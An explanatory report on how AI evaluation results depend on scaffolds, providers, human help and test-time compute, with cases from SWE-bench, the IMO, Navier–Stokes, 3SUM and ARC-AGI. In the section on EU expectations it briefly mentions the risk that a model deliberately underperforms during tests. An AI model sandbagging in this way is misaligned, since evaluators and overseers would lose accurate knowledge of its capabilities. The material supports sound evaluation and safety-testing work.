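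*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Anthropic's own, Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 46 percent of tasks in a programming scaffold and 12 percent in a general-purpose one.

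Gaps like these are hard to interpret because most come from single runs, and some scaffolds may not have been properly connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

Liu and Han compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did a rerun with nothing changed. They also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. The data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between scaffolds on those tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2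 points.

There were exceptions in both directions. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that had reached the output limit. A DeepSeek model's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Other tests of developers' own scaffolds also found little average benefit. On Arjmandi's 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold than in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero. But Opus's results varied widely by task type. In Anthropic's scaffold, it did 9.0 points worse on tasks from existing software and 23.7 points better on programming contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

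METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) instead measured the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, with length defined as the time a person would need. Claude Code did not significantly outperform METR's simple scaffold with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did not significantly outperform METR's more complex scaffold with GPT-5, even though both products are specialized for their makers' models. One possible reason is that the products are designed to work with a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was present.

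*Claw-SWE-Bench* is the main evidence on the other side. It compared seven scaffolds and found substantial differences, with Hermes Agent scoring highest on all three models tested. Xiao also found a large effect on reliability. Out of 68 tasks, the number that the same model solved in all three attempts differed by up to 13 across three scaffolds.

The most likely explanation is that popular coding scaffolds now help strong models about equally, but a missing feature or a poor match between model and scaffold can still lower a model's score a lot. An evaluator can't tell in advance which pairings will lower scores this way, so a 3-point gap between two models tested in different scaffolds is not good evidence that one model is better.

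Even when two scaffolds lead to similar scores, one may need far more computation. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

### Why more questions do not solve the problem

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 benchmarks and found that lengthening a test does little to average out these effects. It measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the order would hold under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored only 0.15 to 0.84.

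With an unlimited number of tasks, their formula for ranking models on one benchmark reduces to this:

**Reliability = M / (M + S/n)**

Results vary partly because of lasting differences between models and partly because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. If these two sources contribute equal variance, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.8. For the benchmarks in the study, adding any number of tasks without adding scaffolds would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

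### Same model, different provider

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model on their own hardware and sell access. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers rejected requests when busy, and others cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than advertised. Through one provider, OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning because the setting never reached the model. Providers served new models noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as possible.

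The software that connects the evaluator to the model also affects scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on a customer service test.

In a more extreme case, reported in *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran a model with the same weights and numerical precision through two providers, on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and databases. It scored 26.12 with the first provider and 62.25 with the second. They later discovered that the first accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed 13. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising a limit of 262,144. They ran the model only once with each provider, so part of the gap could be chance.

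For a company that has to use the first provider, 26.12 is the relevant score, but it would badly mislead someone who planned to run the model on their own machines. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore define the system under test as the combination of the model, provider, numerical precision, reasoning setting, input and output limits, tools, required answer format and evaluation software. They recommend checking before the test that a provider can handle the tasks, then counting any later failure against the system.

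They also point out that when a model's weights are secret, nobody outside the company controls how it is served. Outsiders can therefore test the model only together with the company's service.

### One common scaffold or the best for each model

According to Epoch AI, evaluators can compare models by running them all in one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, but they have to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most that current AI can do. CAIS uses a standard scaffold, running every model in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line.

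The choice can affect the ranking. This table gives the average number of the 45 hardest tasks that two of Liu and Han's models solved, over two runs in each scaffold:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 23.5 | 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 25 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

HY4-Preview beats DeepSeek when both models run in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek wins in OpenCode, and they tie in Claude Code. If each model gets its best scaffold, DeepSeek wins 27 to 25. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

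A common scaffold prevents a developer from winning just because it spent more on the surrounding software. If the scaffold is public, others can also repeat the test cheaply. But no scaffold is neutral. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A score in a common scaffold therefore partly reflects how closely that scaffold resembles the one the model was trained with. The score is also of little use to a buyer of the developer's finished product, who will never use the common scaffold.

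The best scaffold for each model gives that buyer a more useful figure, but which scaffold counts as best depends on how long somebody looked. A developer with 20 engineers will find a better one than an outside tester with one afternoon. Choosing the highest of several scores also rewards luck, as with any repeated attempt. Epoch AI warns that customizing a scaffold for each model can turn into tuning it for the test. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, for example, an automatic method improved a scaffold using feedback from the same tasks that later produced its score. The paper cautions that this gain does not allow a fair comparison with the other scaffolds.

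Changes to scaffolds over time are a problem for both designs. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two new releases a day. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its own SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in scores after that date may not come from better models.

Evaluators could borrow SPEC's base and peak scores. Every model would get a base score in a common scaffold, and a developer could add a peak score in a scaffold of its choice. The gap between the two scores would show how much the choice of scaffold had helped. An evaluator who can afford it should use two or three common scaffolds, because Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that this would improve the ranking more than extra questions would. Zhang and colleagues would accept either a single fixed scaffold or a planned set of several, provided the evaluator discloses its choice.

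### When a weak scaffold hides a danger

Buyers worry that a scaffold makes a model look better than it is, but safety testers have more reason to fear that it makes the model look worse. Suppose a tester puts a model in a simple scaffold, finds that it can't break into a practice network and reports that the risk is low. The developer releases the model, and two months later a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that keeps better notes and retries failed steps. The model can now break in without retraining, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them.

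In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to measure how much such improvements add. They called it the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps:

1. Test a model that took an amount of computation C to train.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and test the model again.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the improvement.
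4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples was Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts, math and dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools added only about 0.1 percent to its training computation.

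Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe much weaker models and many products now have such tools built in. They were rough even at the time, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often compared models from different families. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also does not mean that a model is as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the computation.

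The measure also leaves out the extra computation needed to answer each question. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but each answer took about 80 times as much computation. That much computation might make LATS impractical for a company with a million customers, but an attacker who needs only one working program could still use it.

### What evaluators and the EU now expect

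*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a checklist for elicitation. Testers start with a baseline and a small pilot study, fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and keep trying prompting methods that might help. They keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final test. They record methods that did not work so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

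Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show how they meet the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms during a test. Their testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. The tests must also match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

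The Code also requires test teams to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can look like inability. They need enough computing power for long runs and enough engineers to find software faults that lower the score. For most serious risks, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analyzing a test.

Developers' reports can be compared with these requirements, but only on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for eight companies. It recorded practices such as setting flexible token limits in cyberattack tests and allowing five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

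Testing a model with the prompts and scaffolds available to people who might misuse it is a better standard than searching for the best possible prompt, which might simply contain the answer. But testers have to guess who those people are and what resources they have, and a scaffold that only an expert team can build today may be free to download next year. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers add protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. For example, a developer that considers a model dangerous once it can complete half of a set of attack tasks might add the protections when the model can complete a third.

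## Human help in results credited to AI

The agent that repaired the library's loan software worked without human help, but AI companies also announce results that people helped to produce. A reader who doesn't know about that help will expect the AI to manage without it next time.

Mathematics is a good field for studying human help in results credited to AI, because people can check a result even when they disagree about where it came from. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that once Lean accepts a proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians set out to prove. But a Lean file doesn't record who came up with the ideas in the proof.

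Suppose a company announces that its AI has proved an old conjecture about networks. The company's mathematicians could have contributed at six points:

1. **Choosing the problem.** They read through 200 open conjectures and picked one that looked ready to fall.
2. **Translating it.** They rewrote the conjecture in Lean, or split it into three smaller claims.
3. **Supplying a method.** They suggested a technique from a recent paper.
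4. **Steering.** They stopped the model when it had spent two days on a dead end.
5. **Picking the good output.** They read 40 attempted proofs and kept the one that worked.
6. **Checking or rewriting.** They repaired a gap on page 12 and made the rest readable.

The proof would be equally correct however much of this help the AI received, but a customer without mathematicians could expect the same performance only if the AI had received none.

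### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Google's AlphaProof, with a companion program for geometry, solved four of the six problems in 2024. AlphaProof writes formal proofs, so Google DeepMind's staff first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand.

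In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. They read the problems as the students did and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

| | AlphaProof, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Translation by people | Yes | No | No |
| Time | From minutes to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
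| Tools or internet for the model | Lean | None | None |

The 2025 systems clearly needed less help, since nobody had to translate the problems and the systems kept to the students' time limit. Comparing Google with OpenAI is harder. Google disclosed that its model explored several solutions in parallel, and that it had given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching the IMO. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes this help as slight compared with human contestants' preparation. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, described the exam conditions but gave no similar account of the model's preparation.

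In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the contest's organizers could not validate how much computation the companies had used, whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. OpenAI had hired three former medalists to grade its proofs, while Google had used IMO coordinators. One of the contest's graders objected in *IMO 2025* (2025) that consulting a few coordinators is very different from official grading, and added that the exam changes too much from year to year for an exact comparison.

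That July, the mathematician Terence Tao made the more general argument that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with its resources, the help it gets and how people report its results. He gave the example of the adult who leads each national team, often a professional mathematician. Suppose the leader gave the students several days for each problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let the students work together and steered them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of the six students' solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold. Tao therefore warned against comparing AI systems with one another, or with the students, when each company had chosen its own conditions.

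Even a little help can matter. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* cites a paper in which another team used hints to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, to solve five of the 2025 IMO problems. A table showing only scores would rank that result equal to those of the two companies' unreleased models.

### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of the four statements in its official description of the problem. Statements A and B are that the motion always stays smooth. C and D are that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

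On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex, which shrinks and speeds up until it reaches infinite speed in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then translated it into Lean. Lean accepted every step, so the remaining dispute is about credit.

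OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a good deal of human direction. On September 1 the staff heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They assigned their agents all the open prize problems and some easier ones, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups. One group unexpectedly solved a version of the Euler problem, which is the same question for fluids without friction. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

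Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but was collaborating privately. They had started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in Madrid. Quanta Magazine describes it as stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions of the equations so that together they form a singularity. By 2023 the method had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force, which the official Navier–Stokes problem does not allow. In August 2026, with a lot of help from AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge made it work for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

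According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster believes that news of this progress reached OpenAI, which then adopted the same approach. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was working on that approach, so hearing that OpenAI's proof used a force was "a bright red flag". The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and reports getting no answer. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI at first said the model had received only the problem statement, but that a whole team's work came to light during the same call. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and has called for an independent investigation.

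OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, and it recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. In a statement on September 8, OpenAI conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but called this unlikely.

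Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Even a close resemblance would not show that OpenAI had used the pair's work, because its agents could have found earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the saved copy of the internet they could search, and the official problem mentions a smooth force. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. These could show whether staff had suggested the method, but not what the model had learned in training.

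Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also influenced OpenAI's choice of problem, even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of their work. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumor, which it later traced to them, helped inspire its effort. A rumor that somebody has succeeded makes a hard problem much less risky to attempt. The rumor was not the only encouragement, because Scientific American had already reported in August that some people expected a flood of progress on the problem. Tao fears that if a rumor can set off such an effort, mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

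### A fuller account of who did what

A month later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented another result that began with an AI model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could do much better. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but the result disproves an assumption behind many other results in computer science.

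The paper states near the beginning that Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. According to a note at the end, an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography and asked it to verify and improve some constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session with no human input. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.

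The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm. They replaced one of Claude's steps with other people's published results and worked out a version that answers questions arriving one at a time. They also used Claude to help write the paper, prepare the figures and check details. After they finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean.

This account lets a reader separate the discovery from the finished paper. Its main weakness is that Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not witness the session, so the claim of "no human input" rests on Anthropic's word. The note also doesn't give the number of similar sessions that produced nothing, and if there were hundreds, somebody had to recognize the one worth sharing.

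### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales to describe how independently an AI system worked. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has five levels for research in mathematics and machine learning, from no AI to fully autonomous work, and allows different levels within one project.

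A single grade for a whole project can mislead. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an AI model rated the autonomy of the AI tools they had used at 4 out of 5 for running experiments but only 2 out of 5 for designing the model's architecture. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) therefore describes each stage of research separately, and does not use the stages to divide credit between people and AI.

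Google DeepMind (2026) sorts its own mathematical results by how autonomously its system produced them. Its researchers have proposed three categories: primarily human, human–AI collaboration and essentially autonomous. They would also publish a "human-AI interaction card" with each result, to document what the people and the AI contributed. The six points of human contribution could serve as headings for such a card:

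| | Navier–Stokes | 3SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Staff, after a rumor | An employee chose the field, and Claude moved to this problem |
| Translating it | Staff gave different versions to separate groups | None reported |
| Supplying a method | Disputed, though an earlier form was public | None reported during the session; Claude built on a published algorithm |
| Steering | Staff moved agents and shared ideas between groups | None reported |
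| Picking the good output | OpenAI published two results from a longer list of problems | Number of other sessions not stated |
| Checking or rewriting | An AI model wrote the Lean version | Two researchers simplified and extended the work; an AI model wrote the Lean version |

According to Anthropic, Claude's discovery of the 3SUM algorithm was essentially autonomous, while the published paper was a collaboration. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify because OpenAI's staff steered the work but may not have supplied any mathematical ideas. It was a collaboration if steering counts as a contribution, but someone who counts only ideas could call it essentially autonomous. The completed card is more useful than either label because readers can see the steering and decide how much it matters.

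### Don't human mathematicians have help too?

Human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge started from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and people still credit them with their result. It would be unfair to demand that an AI system invent everything itself.

This objection is right about published work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes kinds of autonomous discovery by how much mathematics a system starts with. A system might start with only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest, or start with everything known and have to go beyond it, and both would count as autonomous. So Claude's use of an algorithm from 1982 is no reason to deny that it found the new one.

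Mathematicians are expected to name the people whose ideas they used, but if a model picked up an idea in training, both the model and its developer may be unable to identify whose idea it was. A person who had read a colleague's unpublished draft would at least know they had read it.

A prize committee decides who deserves credit for one proof, while an evaluator wants to predict how the system will do on the next problem. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the same help will be available again. A model can draw on published mathematics every time, but nobody can count on hearing a rumor that the next problem has already been solved. A customer who wants somebody to move agents between problems, or to turn a proof into a readable paper, will have to find and pay that person.

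## Computing power and money spent during the test

A customer who can find the right people to help an AI system may still be unable to pay for as much computation as its developer used. Most AI systems give better answers with more computation, so a score can mislead if it is reported without the amount used.

### How more computation buys a better answer

The simplest way to use more computing power during a test is to let the model reason for longer. A model with a limit of 2,000 tokens may have to submit the result of the first approach it tries. With 50,000 tokens, it can check that result, find a mistake and start again.

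A developer can also have the model answer the same question many times and then choose one answer. The method of choosing, called a selector, might be a program that tests each piece of code, a vote among the answers, or a second model that grades them.

For large tasks, the developer can use a team of agents. For example, 20 agents could each search one part of a big program for faults. The team finishes sooner than a single agent would, but it usually uses more computation in total, because every agent must read the background material and some of the others' reports.

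If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is right) is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 20 percent, ten attempts all fail 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11 percent, so at least one succeeds 89 percent of the time. But the user now has ten answers, of which about eight are wrong. What the user ends up with depends on the selector:

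| Selector | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 89% |
| A checker that accepts all right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones | 69% |
| A random choice | 20% |

With the imperfect checker, the user takes the first answer it accepts. Out of every 100 answers, the checker accepts the 20 right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so even with unlimited attempts the user would get a right answer only 71 percent of the time. Voting can be less accurate than choosing an answer at random. If 20 percent of the answers are right and 35 percent share the same mistake, the mistake will get the most votes in almost every large vote.

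The formula also overstates success when some questions are much harder than others. A model that averages 20 percent might solve half of the questions 40 percent of the time and never solve the rest. Ten attempts would then produce a right answer to about 50 percent of the questions, not 89 percent.

Some published scores depend on choosing between runs using information that ordinary users would not have. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, tested a scaffold on games whose rules the player has to discover. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a different model or a higher setting and kept the better score. This produced totals of 99 percent with Anthropic's models and 95 percent with OpenAI's. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule, but it relies on scores that compare the player's moves with those of people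 who have already played the game. Someone facing a new game would have no such score to use in deciding whether to try again.

### OpenAI's o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

The best-known case of buying a higher score is from December 2024, when OpenAI let the ARC Prize foundation test a preview of its o3 model. The test was the original version of François Chollet's reasoning test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two levels of computation:

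| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

According to ARC Prize, the higher setting used about 172 times as much computation as the lower one. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so almost all of the extra computation went into generating more samples. The higher setting solved about 12 more of the private puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Only the lower setting's score qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000.

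OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed. But the training can't easily explain the gap between the two scores, because the same model produced both. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, so neither score applies to the product customers could buy.

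The costs are less certain than the scores, because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the cost of the lower setting on the public puzzles as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the higher setting from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000, after deciding that OpenAI's most expensive model, o1-pro, was a better guide to the price. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

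ARC Prize seems to have missed one figure in that revision. Its page still lists $66,772 for the lower setting on the public puzzles, but the 111 million tokens it reports would cost $8,880 at $80 per million. Readers can correct the figure only because ARC Prize published the token count as well as the cost.

### Cost and score on the ARC tests since then

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 a puzzle. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) calculate that this was about 390 times cheaper than o3's higher setting, and attribute the drop largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than o3's lower setting, but its cost was only a little more than half lower. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence of progress in efficiency, because it scored 93.0 percent for $1.88 a puzzle,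 about a fourteenth of the cost of o3's lower setting.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on it at $13.62 a puzzle. ARC Prize also runs a competition with a much tighter budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (December 2026) that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent.

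The leading models now have little room to improve on these tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the scaffold. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a scaffold that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 percent with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard scaffold, at 81.2 percent.

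More reasoning does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of an earlier model, released in September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
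| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard scaffold, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27 points higher. It probably cost less because the cost of a game depends on the number of moves as well as the thinking behind each one, and a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves. Keeping the model's reasoning also means it doesn't have to work things out again. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in the one that kept its reasoning.

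### When vendors worked on the price

Database vendors had to report costs long before AI developers did. Shanley explains that vendors often quoted only part of the tested system's cost until the TPC made DebitCredit's five-year total price mandatory. The TPC then divided that price by the system's speed so that buyers could compare systems by price per transaction per second.

Once the price was part of the result, vendors could improve the result by lowering the price instead of raising the speed. TPC-A required ten terminals for each transaction per second, so taking $100 off the price of a terminal lowered the published figure by $1,000. That was a large saving when the fastest system cost $4,873 for each transaction per second. Morgan (2004) recalls in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon* that vendors soon created surprisingly cheap special terminals. The testers simulated the users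 with software, so a cheaper terminal could lower the price without affecting the speed.

Vendors also applied "large systems" discounts of up to 40 or 50 percent, which typical customers could get only in the most competitive situations. A 50 percent discount on everything halves the price per transaction, just as doubling the speed would. In 2004 the TPC's members agreed that vendors must show the discount on each component and use the price for buying a single one.

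Even an honestly reported price can reflect the benchmark's rules more than a customer's needs. TPC-C, a later benchmark, tied the size of the database to the number of users. By 2004 a very powerful server needed tens of terabytes of disks to run it, far more than companies used in practice. Disks were typically about half of the total cost, so a vendor with cheap disks had a big advantage that had little to do with its processor or database.

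An AI company could similarly make a model look cheaper by cutting its price for the month in which evaluators test it, or by quoting a discounted rate for requests that can wait until night. An evaluator can prevent much of this by using a price available to any customer on the day of the test for the same speed of service.

The TPC's ratio is harder to adapt. Two database servers can often handle nearly twice as many transactions as one, so dividing price by speed gives a reasonable idea of what a larger system would cost. Accuracy does not add up this way. If a small model solves 40 percent of a set of tasks at 1 cent per attempt, and a large model solves 80 percent at 10 cents per attempt, the small model solves five times as many tasks per dollar. But running it ten times may only solve the same easy tasks again, so a customer who needs the hard ones has to buy the large model.

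### Plotting score against cost

Evaluators can plot each system's accuracy against its cost instead of using the ratio. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommends this plot for designing agents because it lets developers look for ways to lower the cost without losing accuracy.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) draws a slightly stricter frontier, which allows for mixing systems. Take three invented agents:

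| Agent | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 50% |
| B | $5 | 60% |
| C | $9 | 80% |

No single agent beats B on both cost and accuracy. But a customer who randomly sends half of the tasks to A and half to C pays an average of $5 and gets 65 percent of them solved. B therefore falls below the line joining A and C, and a customer who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to buy it.

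On average, fewer than a third of the models that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested were on the frontier of cost and accuracy for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on it for only one of nine benchmarks, so for the other eight, customers could have got the same accuracy or better for less. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven of the nine. A model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, because the cheapest one is always on it unless another matches its price.

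These plots usually show only the cost of running an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes this variable cost from the fixed cost of finding good prompts and settings. It describes an experiment that increased fixed spending by automatically searching for worked examples that would make an agent cheaper to run while keeping it accurate on a question-answering test. A plot of running costs shows the saving from such a search but omits the cost of the search.

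Safety testers need to know what a model can do with a large computing budget. At the lower setting, o3 failed about 24 of the 100 private ARC puzzles, and the higher setting roughly halved that number. If the puzzles had been steps in a cyberattack, a tester who used only the lower setting would have missed about 12 steps that the model could complete. Testers should run the model at several budgets and report whether its score is still rising at the largest. If it is, the score shows only the minimum the model can do, but if it has leveled off, an attacker with more money probably won't get much further by the same method.

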